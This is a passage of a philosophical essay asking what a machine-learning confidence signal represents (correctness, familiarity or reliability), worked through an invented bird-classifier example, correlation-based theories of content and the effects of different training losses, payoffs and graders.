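# What a trained confidence signal represents: accounts based on correlation, training and use

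## Confidence signals and the question of what they represent

A confidence signal is a single number that a trained system produces and that people or other components take as a measure of how far they can rely on one of its outputs. An image classifier usually produces one along with the name of the object in a photograph. A language model produces one when a user asks how sure it is of an answer, and engineers can extract others from its internal activations without asking it. These numbers affect decisions. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the number falls below a threshold.

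The obvious interpretation of a high number is that it represents correctness, meaning that the answer is right. But it may instead represent familiarity, meaning that the input resembles the system's training data, or reliability, meaning that the system is in an internal state of a kind that usually leads to right answers. The three usually occur together, and a high number is then accurate on any of these readings. But if the system is confidently wrong about an ordinary photograph, the high number is false if it represents correctness and true if it represents familiarity.

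Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of the psychology of self-evaluation, uses "confidence" only for a degree of belief in the success of one's own mental operations, and "certainty" for degrees of belief about anything else. That definition suits people, who have beliefs about themselves. One disputed question is whether a number in a classifier is also about the classifier's own operations, so calling the number "confidence" does not settle what it represents. The theories that bear on this dispute come from the philosophy of mind and mostly concern the perceptions and beliefs of animals and people.

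### How a system comes to have a confidence signal

The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the largest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes. The classifier computes a raw score for every class it knows, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest number to detect wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data. It ranked answers well on a standard set of handwritten digits, where a randomly chosen right answer had a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. But it was badly off as a probability, since wrong answers averaged 86% and random noise got 91%.

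A developer can also train a separate part of the system on whether past answers were right. This can be a head, which is an extra output layer on the network, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 trivia questions to train a probe on a language model's internal state just before it answers. They then measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and the actual share of right answers. For one model, on further questions from the same collection, the probe's error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe that keeps learning while the model trains, but the probe's errors are used to update only the probe.

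Detectors of unfamiliar inputs make up a third group. If a developer has examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they can train a classifier to separate the two. If they have only familiar examples, they usually measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried both, using the trained classifier as a benchmark for the best that any score based on features could do. They argue that a network trained only to sort its own classes often lacks the information to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane has the features that separate them.

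Finally, a developer can train a model directly on the reward for answering or abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a language model 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above 0 only when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which makes this threshold 50%, and a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which makes it about 99%.

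*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a similar scoring rule and warns that it gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of success. The experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) support this warning. Below a critical penalty, a small language model kept answering nearly everything. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems, including every one that it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before the training. A gate that abstains this often carries almost no information about the individual problem.

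One system can have several of these signals at once. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the same models' self-reported confidence, the agreement among five sampled answers and the spread of those answers. On one openly available model, they also used probes and a trained estimator of correctness. One of their procedures hands a case to a human whenever the model's confidence falls below a fitted threshold, and any of the signals taken from the model's outputs can serve as that confidence. These signals may not agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in a model's activations which predicts accuracy lies nearly at right angles to the direction behind its stated confidence. Two nearly independent signals could still represent the same thing, one of them badly, but claiming that they do requires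 an account of what each represents.

### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the item that does the representing, from its content, the condition under which the vehicle is accurate. The vehicle of a confidence signal is the number itself, as stored in the computer's memory or shown on the screen. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says the purpose of the word "vehicle" is to let us describe the item while leaving its content open. For example, an engineer can record when the number rises and what happens downstream when it does, without deciding whether it represents correctness or familiarity.

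The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions that a full theory has to answer: why a state represents anything at all, and why it has the particular content it has. Disagreement about confidence signals is mostly over the second question, since everyone who uses these signals already treats them as representing something. One of the views below also gives a deflationary answer to the first.

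Machine learning uses the word "representation" more loosely, in a way that avoids both questions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation as any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) identifies an even looser sense, in which any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. In that sense, a typical confidence signal represents correctness, familiarity and reliability, because it carries some information about each. This is harmless for many engineering purposes, but it does not help determine whether a particular "high" was a mistake.

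A mistake of this kind is a misrepresentation, in which the vehicle occurs but the condition it represents does not hold. Many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent at all. To see why, suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. Joan has a belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it instead. We want to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this theory she has not, because the fox is now among the causes of the belief, so the belief must mean something like "a cat or a small fox", which is true. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent error, so no state could ever misrepresent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting contents.

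The same thing happens if one applies the theory to the digit classifier that gave 91% for random noise. Noise caused the number, so the number would represent "a clear digit or noise" and would not be wrong. But engineers do criticize such numbers, and much of their vocabulary assumes that the numbers can be wrong. Calling a signal overconfident means that it was high when some condition did not hold. Calibration error compares the number with the share of right answers, so using it as a measure of error assumes that the number represents correctness. If the number in fact represented familiarity, a high value on a wrong answer to an ordinary question would not be overconfident.

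An account of content must therefore leave room for error, but this requirement does not single out one content. The standard illustration is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in its pond is nearly always a fly. If someone rolls a small dark pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. If the state in the frog's visual system represents a fly, it misrepresents the pellet. It also does so if it represents frog food, provided the pellet is not edible. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, it is accurate. All three proposals allow for some errors, and they agree about almost everything that happens in the pond. Philosophers call content indeterminate when the facts do not settle which of several such candidates is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists serious defenders of each of the three contents, as well as philosophers who think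 the frog's state has no single content.

### A bird classifier and its gate

A confidence signal raises much the same question as the frog's visual state, and an example with invented numbers shows exactly where the candidate answers differ. A network names the bird in a photograph and also outputs "high" or "low", a confidence signal with only two values (1 and 0). For each of 1,000 photographs, someone who knows all the facts has recorded whether the name was correct (C), whether the photograph was familiar, meaning that it resembled the training photographs (F), and whether the network's internal state was reliable (R).

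Suppose the network's internal states are sorted into kinds. A state is reliable if, over a long record, states of its kind lead to the right name at least nine times in ten. Because reliability is a property of the kind, a reliable state can still produce a wrong name, as it does in 20 of the cases below.

| Correct (C) | Familiar (F) | Reliable (R) | Cases | "High" | "Low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
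| yes | yes | yes | 850 | 840 | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| no | yes | yes | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| yes | no | yes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| no | no | no | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | **Total** | 1,000 | 890 | 110 |

The signal feeds a gate, which accepts the network's answer on "high" and hands the photograph over to a person on "low". An accepted answer scores 1 point if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, and a case handed over scores 0. This is the scoring rule of the abstention schemes above with the penalty λ set to 5, so accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is above 5/6, or about 83%.

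The gate accepts 890 answers, of which 855 are right and 35 are wrong, so it scores 855 − 175 = 680 points. Without any signal, the sensible policy would be to accept everything, because 905 of the 1,000 answers are right, which is above 83%. That policy scores 905 − 475 = 430 points. The signal therefore adds 250 points, all from the 110 photographs that the gate hands over, where it gives up 50 right answers and avoids 60 wrong ones. An ideal gate, which accepted all the right answers and no others, would score 905.

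The signal is useful but imperfect whatever it represents, but which of its outputs are misrepresentations depends on its content. For example, the network names a photograph of a willow tit a marsh tit. The two birds look very similar, the training set contained plenty of photographs of both, and the internal state is one that usually accompanies a correct "marsh tit" answer. This is one of the 18 wrong answers that got "high" with a familiar input and a reliable state. The signal misrepresented this case if "high" represents correctness, but was accurate if it represents familiarity or reliability. Another example is a pencil drawing of a puffin that is quite unlike the training photographs, but puts the network into its usual puffin state and gets the right name and a "high". In this case, the signal was wrong only if it represents familiarity.

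For most of the 1,000 photographs, the choice of reading makes no difference to whether the signal is accurate. Of the 890 "high" outputs, 840 are accurate on all three readings and 5 are inaccurate on all three, which leaves 45 where the readings disagree. The gate's score does not directly help to choose between the readings, since it is 680 points whatever "high" represents. The table also does not show how the signal was produced. A head trained on right and wrong answers and a detector trained on familiar and unfamiliar photographs could, by coincidence, have given the same 890 "high" and 110 "low" outputs for the same photographs.

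There are five accounts of what fixes the signal's content. On the simplest, the signal represents whichever condition it correlates with best, which can be found by counting from the table. On another, it represents what training shaped it to indicate. This is close to the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating. On Ruth Millikan's account, the content is what must hold for the component that uses the signal, here the gate, to do its job in the way that explains why the component is there. Nicholas Shea combines function and information, and identifies the content with the correlation that directly explains how the system succeeds at its task. Others hold that the signal means only what its users take it to mean, or that nothing settles which of the three contents it has.

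## The view that the signal represents what it best correlates with

The simplest of the five accounts is that "high" represents whichever condition it correlates with best. This is close to how many neuroscientists work. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and looked for the stimulus that made each cell respond most. Artiga and Sebastián observe in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that many neuroscientists still identify what a cell in early vision represents with the stimulus most likely to produce a strong response. Similarly, if a probe can predict some condition from a network's activations, interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, often treat this as evidence that the activations represent the condition.

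The account is also easy to apply, since one can get the answer from the counts without knowing how the developer trained the network or what the gate is for.

### From certainty to comparison

Correlation comes in degrees, so the account has to specify how strong a correlation must be for the signal to represent a condition. Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) sets the strictest requirement. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that a condition holds if the probability of the condition is 1 given the signal and certain background facts, but less than 1 given the background facts alone. A state can represent a condition only if it carries the information that the condition holds.

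By this standard, "high" carries no information about any of the three candidates. Of the 890 "high" outputs, 855 occurred with a right answer, 863 with a reliable state and 880 with a familiar photograph. In 5 cases none of the three conditions held, so "high" does not even carry the information that at least one of them does. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that the definition fails in the same way for most signals that animals rely on. Dretske tried to protect the definition by treating some background conditions as fixed, such as a doorbell's wires being intact. But children sometimes ring doorbells and run away, so even with intact wires a ring does not make it certain that a visitor is there.

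The requirement also makes error impossible, because a signal that guarantees a condition never occurs without that condition. Dretske answered that a signal cannot err while the system is learning but can err afterwards. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the same difficulties reappear within the learning period.

One could lower the required probability, but any number would be arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.95, "high" would represent all three conditions. At 0.98 it would represent only familiarity, and at 0.99 none of them. Sebastián and Artiga say in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that this arbitrariness is why later theories compare probabilities instead of setting a minimum. On these theories, a state represents the condition it is most strongly related to.

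The answer then depends on how one measures the strength of the relation. Scarantino distinguishes overall support from incremental support. A signal's overall support for a condition is the probability of the condition given the signal, and its incremental support is how much the signal changes the condition's probability. "High" gives familiarity the most overall support, at 0.989, but very little incremental support, because 97% of all the photographs were familiar. Familiarity would be the most probable of the three conditions even given a broken signal that was "high" for every photograph.

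| Measure | Correct | Familiar | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the condition before the signal | 0.905 | 0.970 | 0.880 |
| Probability of the condition given "high" | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Probability of "high" given the condition | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.981 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.287 |

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the signal's value reduces uncertainty about whether the condition holds. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Reliability ranks first and familiarity last by mutual information and by the probability of "high" given the condition, but familiarity ranks first by the probability of the condition given "high". So which condition the signal best correlates with depends on the measure chosen.

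### Usher's two conditions

The psychologist Marius Usher has an argument for a particular choice. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on this occasion. Let *v* be a state of the system, such as "high", and let *x* be a condition that it might represent. In the form that Sebastián and Artiga give the theory, *v* represents *x* if and only if:

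1. P(*v* | *x*) > P(*v* | *y*) for every other candidate condition *y*, and
2. P(*x* | *v*) > P(*x* | *w*) for every other representational state *w* of the system.

In words, *x* must be the condition that makes *v* most probable, and *v* must be the state that makes *x* most probable. Both inequalities come from the mutual information between one particular state and one particular condition, which is the logarithm of P(*v* | *x*)/P(*v*), or equivalently of P(*x* | *v*)/P(*x*). When we compare conditions for a given state, P(*v*) is constant, so only P(*v* | *x*) matters. Likewise, when we compare states for a given condition, P(*x*) is constant, so only P(*x* | *v*) matters.

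The direction of the probabilities matters for how the theory treats error. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher 2004) gives the example of a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Its "danger" state usually occurs when there is no danger, so P(danger | state) is low. But danger is more likely to produce the state than anything else is, so the state still represents danger, and most of its occurrences are mistakes.

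By these conditions, the bird classifier's "high" signal represents reliability. The probability of "high" is 0.981 when the state is reliable, compared with 0.945 when the answer is correct and 0.907 when the photograph is familiar. The probability of a reliable state is 0.970 given "high" but only 0.155 given "low", the signal's only other value. By the same test, "low" represents unreliability, since the signal is "low" for 78% of unreliable states, 67% of unfamiliar photographs and 63% of wrong answers. On this account, 27 of the 890 "high" outputs were misrepresentations, but the one for the willow tit was not.

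The philosopher Chris Eliasmith holds a similar theory. His *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (2005) describes the two directions of probability as the observer's perspective and the animal's. An experimenter who controls the stimulus can measure how probable it makes the response, but the animal has only its own response and has to infer from it what is in the world. The gate is in the animal's position because it receives "high" without the photograph, so its score depends on the probability of a right answer given "high". Usher's first condition compares candidate contents from the observer's perspective. If it had compared them from the animal's, the answer would have been familiarity.

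### What happens when the inputs change

These probabilities depend on which cases one counts. Suppose a website installs the classifier and its visitors upload drawings as well as photographs, adding 200 drawings like the pencil puffin (correct and reliable, but unfamiliar) to the original 1,000 cases. Half of such cases got "high" before, so suppose half of these do too. The probability of "high" given reliability falls from 0.981 to 0.892 (963 of 1,080), while the probability of "high" given familiarity is still 0.907, because none of the new cases is familiar. Familiarity now meets the second condition as well, so "high" now represents familiarity. But the network has not changed, and it would give the same output for any given photograph. Reliability would still have higher mutual information with the signal than familiarity (0.147 bits to 0.117), so two measures that agreed about the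 original photographs now disagree.

Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection using droneflies, which are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators that avoid bees avoid them too. They argue that if content depends on how common things are, killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. This objection does not quite work against Usher's first condition, because the probability that a bee triggers the state does not depend on how many bees there are. But reliability, unlike being a bee, covers cases that affect the signal very differently. The probability of "high" given reliability is an average over photographs and drawings, so it changes with their proportions.

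Usher accepts that content can change, and cites an experiment on monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to cats during this task and to long-legged animals after the experimenters changed the task. Usher concludes that these cells came to represent long-legged animals. This is plausible because the cells themselves responded differently after the change. The same reasoning does not apply to the classifier, where only the uploads changed.

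An obvious reply is to fix a reference population and let the correlations there settle the content. Usher says that in practice neuroscientists use a neutral context, assuming that circumstances favoring one candidate balance those favoring another. An experimenter can approximate a neutral context by showing a cell each stimulus equally often. But it is unclear what proportion of drawings would be neutral for a bird classifier, and the example shows that the content can depend on that proportion.

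The training photographs are a less arbitrary choice, and they would also help explain how a signal can go wrong after deployment. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, holds that a signal's content is the complete list of changes it makes to the probabilities of events. In the original population, "high" raises the probability of reliability by 0.140 bits, of correctness by 0.086 and of familiarity by 0.028. A single wrong answer does not make this content false, because "high" did raise the probability of a right one. But Isaac conjectures that a signal may misrepresent if the probabilities that fixed its content differ from the probabilities when it occurs, as they would on the website. This reply needs a reason to privilege the training photographs over later ones. If the reason is that they made the signal what it is, then the content depends partly on the signal's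 history, and correlation alone does not fix it.

Scarantino discusses another solution, Ruth Millikan's, which counts only the cases sampled by the animal or species that uses the signal. For the classifier, these would be the uploads that reach the gate. This gives a definite population, but identical copies of the network installed on two websites could then have signals with different contents.

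On this view, what a signal represents can also change when the developer adds a component. Suppose the network gets a second confidence signal, and its "high" makes a reliable state 0.98 probable. The original "high" makes a reliable state only 0.970 probable, so it now fails Usher's second condition for reliability. It still fails the first condition for correctness and familiarity, so it represents none of the three. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about perception. Sight and hearing can both represent the path of a moving object, although one of them is bound to be at least slightly more informative. Since many systems have several confidence signals, this is a serious problem for the view. One could count roughly equal probabilities as ties, but Artiga and Sebastián reply that redundant signals need not be even roughly equal.

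### Correlates that nobody uses and correlates inside the network

The comparison so far included only three candidates, but Usher's first condition allows any state of affairs. Suppose the bird fills the frame in 500 of the original photographs, and 495 of these got "high". The probability of "high" given that the bird fills the frame is then 0.990, which is higher than the probability given reliability, and the second condition holds too. So "high" would represent that the bird fills the frame, although the gate doesn't use this fact and nobody installed the gate to find large birds. "High" would then be a misrepresentation when it accompanied a correct answer about a distant eagle.

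Artiga and Sebastián's dronefly example shows the same problem in nature. Bees could evolve to look less like typical bees, because predators have less reason to avoid insects with that appearance when many of them are harmless. Droneflies might then trigger the predator's state more reliably than bees do. Yet a predator in that state refuses to eat, which makes sense if the state represents a bee, or something dangerous, but not if it represents a dronefly.

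The first condition also favors narrow candidates. The signal was "high" in 840 of the 850 cases where the answer was correct, the photograph familiar and the state reliable. That is a probability of 0.988, so the combination scores higher on this condition than reliability alone. Sebastián and Artiga set aside the problem of excluding artificial candidates, such as "red or a unicorn", because every theory that explains content in natural terms faces it. But "correct, familiar and reliable" is not especially artificial, and an engineer might well want a signal for it.

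Other strong correlates are inside the network. Suppose the network computes "high" by checking whether an internal score is above 0.5. Then "high" and a score above 0.5 each have probability 1 given the other. No condition outside the network can correlate better with "high", so on this view "high" would represent the score. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory. The photograph affects the signal only through the network's activations, so the signal cannot share more information with anything in the photograph than with those activations.

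Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a brain area that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Cells there should correlate at least as well with activity earlier in the visual system as with faces, so the theory implies that they represent that activity. Sebastián and Artiga have also used this to raise an objection about metarepresentation, which bears on whether a confidence signal is about the system's own state. Reliability may have correlated best with the signal in the bird example partly for the same reason. It is a property of the internal state from which the network computes the signal, so it is the closest of the three candidates to the signal.

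Defenders of the view can reply by restricting the candidates. There are several proposals:

- The philosopher Robert Rupert allows only natural kinds, which are the categories that successful sciences use. If this is a generous list, Artiga and Sebastián object, it includes patterns of neural activity, and the problem remains. If it is a strict list, it excludes things that some states do represent. A strict list would probably also exclude correctness, familiarity and reliability.
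- Usher compares only the kinds that the network knows. A bird classifier knows species of bird, and none of the three candidates is a species.
- Eliasmith excludes anything that an internal computation connects to the state in question. This removes the score, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. It may also remove reliability, in which case correctness wins by 0.945 to 0.907. Whether a confidence signal can be about the system's own state is one of the things in dispute, so a rule that excludes such contents in advance needs a separate defense.

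Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, also gives a rule for choosing among quantities that one can decode from the same cells. If one can decode both an object's position and the square of its position, he says the cells represent position, because position is a standard category in the sciences and its square is not. For the bird classifier, this rule might exclude odd combinations of conditions, but it does not choose between correctness and familiarity, because engineers have standard measures for both.

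Artiga and Sebastián suggest that appealing to function might solve the problem. A state could have the function of representing something distant, such as a face, even though it correlates better with something nearer. But they add that if function can override the stronger correlation, it is not obvious that correlation plays any important role in determining what the state represents. Shea's view, discussed below, does give correlation such a role.

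## The view that training fixes the content

Adding drawings to the uploads changed what "high" correlated with, although the network stayed the same. If the training photographs fix the signal's content, that content did not change. This view needs a reason to give the training photographs a special role, which a theory of functions provides.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, pumping is its function and thumping is not, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart that has stopped is failing at its function, because it is still supposed to pump blood. Teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on functions, explains misrepresentation as a failure of this kind. The argument for a trained network has three premises and involves the network's weights, the adjustable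 numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

1. Training preserves a network's weights because of an effect that they had.
2. If something persists because of an effect that it had, producing that effect is its function.
3. A signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

On this view, if training preserved the weights behind "high" because "high" indicated some condition, then "high" represents that condition, even if it correlates better with something else. For example, "high" would represent that the bird fills the frame only if this correlation helped to explain why the head has its weights.

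### Selection and recruitment

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this idea of function to language models. During training, an algorithm compares the word the model predicts with the word that actually comes next and computes a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. It then changes the weights to lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is a form of artificial selection, and that an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss.

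Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting words. This is their answer to a skeptic who might say that a model trained to predict words has only that function. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A probe of the model's activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed too. The loss depended only on moves, so if the activations represent the board, training gave them a function that one cannot identify from the loss.

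Dretske's later work, especially *Explaining Behavior* (1988), describes how a state could acquire a function through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state's correlation with red pellets partly explains why the bird learns this. On Dretske's account, learning has recruited the state as an indicator of red pellets, so it now represents them, whereas before it only carried information about them.

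Butlin argues that an image classifier can meet the same conditions. Some pattern of its activations might correlate with photographs of pandas, and training would connect this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Similarly, some pattern in the bird classifier might usually accompany right answers, and training would connect it to "high" for that reason. Learning recruits the pattern here, and "high" is the output that the pattern controls. Learning would recruit "high" itself only if the gate learned to accept answers when the signal is "high", but the developer built the gate to do so. A defender of the account could say that "high" inherits its content from the pattern.

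*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) presents a dilemma for Dretske about how strong the correlation behind recruitment must be. If it must be perfect, the account can pick out one content, but it rules out mistakes during learning, as Dretske's earlier theory did. If a weaker correlation is enough, too many conditions qualify. Flies and small dark specks, for example, both correlate to some extent with the reward of a meal. The bird classifier has the same problem, because right answers, familiar photographs and reliable states mostly occurred together in training.

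Buckner quotes Dretske's remark that without a determinate function one can always excuse a system from error by changing what it was supposed to indicate. For example, someone could excuse the "high" for the willow tit by claiming that the signal was only supposed to indicate familiarity. But a trained network, unlike an animal, comes with a record of what the developer trained it on, so the obvious reply is that the signal is supposed to indicate whatever its training labels recorded.

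### What a label stands for

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Describing the network's structure does not answer her question, because a network with the same structure could have learned to predict political affiliation or favorite movies from different training examples.

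Cappelen and Dever suggest, without relying on functions, that the training examples give the output its meaning. They adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which someone first attaches a name to a person and later speakers pick up the name from one another. These speakers can refer to the person even if most of their beliefs about that person are false. For SmartCredit, training on cases that programmers labeled "high risk" or "low risk" corresponds to attaching the name. Cappelen and Dever say they do not endorse this theory and only want to show that theories of its kind can apply to AI systems.

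Cappelen and Dever's discussion also raises a problem for the functional view, because people sometimes label cases wrongly. Suppose a programmer labels past borrowers "high risk" if they defaulted, but mistakenly gives the label to three who did not. The programmer meant the label to indicate high risk, but the property the labeled borrowers actually share is being either high risk or one of those three. Cappelen and Dever describe one version of the theory on which the content is the intended property, and another on which it is the shared property.

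Suppose the people who marked the bird classifier's training answers could not tell willow tits from marsh tits and accepted "marsh tit" for both. If the label stands for what they meant, "high" represents correctness and was wrong about the willow tit. If it stands for what the accepted answers had in common, "high" represents "right, or a willow tit called a marsh tit" and was accurate. The disjunction problem therefore also arises inside the training set.

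### What a right/wrong label trains

Even with perfect labels, "training target" is ambiguous. It can mean the label that the loss compares the signal with in each case or the output that minimizes the average loss, and these can differ.

Suppose the developer adds a head that outputs a number *c* between 0 and 1. The label *y* is 1 if the network named the bird correctly and 0 if it did not, and the loss is the squared error (*c* − *y*)². The head receives only the network's internal state, so suppose it gives the same *c* to all states of one kind. If a proportion *p* of these states led to right answers, the average loss is

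*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on *c*, and (*c* − *p*)² is smallest when *c* = *p*. So the best output equals the proportion of such states that led to right answers.

For example, suppose 20 photographs put the network into the same kind of state, and it identifies 18 of the birds correctly. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, which averages 0.09. An output of 1.0 gives no loss for the right answers and a loss of 1 for each wrong one, which averages 0.10. An output of 0.8 also averages 0.10. Training therefore moves the head's output toward 0.9, even though every label was 1 or 0.

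So training on correctness labels produces an estimate of reliability. If the developer displays "high" whenever *c* is at least 0.9, a perfectly trained head would give "high" for exactly the reliable states, as defined in the first section. The bird classifier's signal is what one might expect from an imperfect head of this kind. It fails to match correctness in 85 of the 1,000 cases (35 wrong answers with "high" and 50 right answers with "low"), but fails to match reliability in only 44.

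The derivation does not show that the signal represents reliability. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain is talking about tomorrow's rain, although the best forecast equals the proportion of similar days on which it rains. Likewise, 0.9 could represent that this answer is right, with a certain degree of confidence. The willow tit case supports this reading because it raised the loss, so training treated it as an error. But no change in the output for that kind of state would have lowered the average loss, which supports the reliability reading. Both points about the training are correct, so the derivation does not decide between the readings.

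What the head learns to output depends on the loss as well as the label. Log loss, which is −log *c* for a right answer and −log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, has the same best output as squared error. But if the loss is the plain distance between *c* and *y*, the average loss is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is smallest at *c* = 1 whenever *p* is above one half. For the 20 photographs, an output of 1.0 would then give an average loss of 0.10, and an output of 0.9 would give 0.18. Trained on the same labels with this loss, the head would learn to indicate whether the answer is more likely right than wrong.

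Squared error and log loss also penalize extreme mistakes differently, which can matter if the network cannot reach the best output. Cappelen and Dever compare outputs of 0.01 and 0.001 for an applicant who is high risk. The second is less than 2% worse by their version of squared error, but 50% worse by log loss. They imagine that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. They suggest that if content is the simplest property that the outputs fit well, the outputs might represent high risk by one measure and "a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk" by the other. Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever interpretation gives the people who use the outputs the most knowledge. But that choice depends on how common speculators are and what the bank does with the score, so training alone would not fix the content.

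### Familiarity labels, payoffs and graders

If the labels record whether each photograph was familiar, the same derivation gives the proportion of familiar photographs among those that led to the state. Suppose a head can distinguish only reliable states from unreliable ones. Trained on right/wrong labels for the 1,000 photographs, it would output 0.977 for reliable states (860 of 880) and 0.375 for unreliable ones (45 of 120). Trained on familiarity labels, it would output 0.989 and 0.833. Both heads give a higher number to reliable states, but the second head's 0.833 for unreliable states would be a bad estimate of correctness.

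The developer could instead train the signal on the points the gate earns. Under the gate's scoring rule, accepting answers from states with a proportion *p* of right answers earns 6*p* − 5 points per photograph. This is 0.4 points when 18 of 20 answers are right, 0.1 when 17 are right and −0.2 when 16 are right, so the best signal is "high" in the first two cases and "low" in the third. Training on squared error would produce the outputs 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, but training on points distinguishes only whether *p* is above or below 5/6. A state with 17 right answers in 20 is unreliable by the first section's definition, yet "high" earns more points there than "low". So this training gives "high" a function closer to marking answers worth accepting than to marking reliable states.

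Developers often don't have the right answer to every training question, so they use a grader, which may be a person or another model. If a proportion *p* of the answers are right, and the grader passes a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the best output is *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*). If 18 of 20 answers are right and the grader passes all of those and half of the wrong ones, the best output is 0.95. If both wrong answers were willow tits and the grader could not tell the two birds apart, it would pass all 20. Training would then move the head's output away from the true proportion, 0.9, which would have a loss of 0.01, and toward 1.0, which would have none.

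The table shows how each kind of training treats a "high" for the two photographs from the first section.

| What training compares the signal with | Best output for a kind of state | Willow tit called a marsh tit | Puffin drawing, correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong label, squared error | Proportion of right answers | Misses the label | Matches the label |
| Familiar/unfamiliar label, squared error | Proportion of familiar photographs | Matches the label | Misses the label |
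| The gate's payoff | "High" if more than 5/6 of answers are right | Loses 5 points | Gains 1 point |
| Verdict of a grader who confuses the two tits | Proportion that the grader passes | Matches the label | Matches the label |

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes training a language model to predict text from fine-tuning it on feedback about its responses. On its account, training on text prediction changes the weights because of how probable words are after other words. Probable continuations are usually appropriate, but their appropriateness does not drive the change. Fine-tuning on feedback, however, tends to select against inappropriate responses because they are inappropriate. By the same reasoning, if a competent person marks answers as wrong because they are wrong, a confidence signal trained on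 those marks has the function of indicating correctness. This is a reason to doubt that the signal represents what the grader would approve just because its weights persist only if they match the grader's verdicts.

But inappropriateness affects fine-tuning only through somebody's judgment, so fine-tuning does not correct an inappropriate response that the judge misses. One can trace the causes further back and say that the judge usually rejects a response because it is inappropriate. The same reasoning applies to predicting text, though, since writers usually choose their words because they are appropriate. Calling correctness the target, rather than the grader's approval, therefore requires a rule for how far back to trace the causes.

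### Whether training is selection

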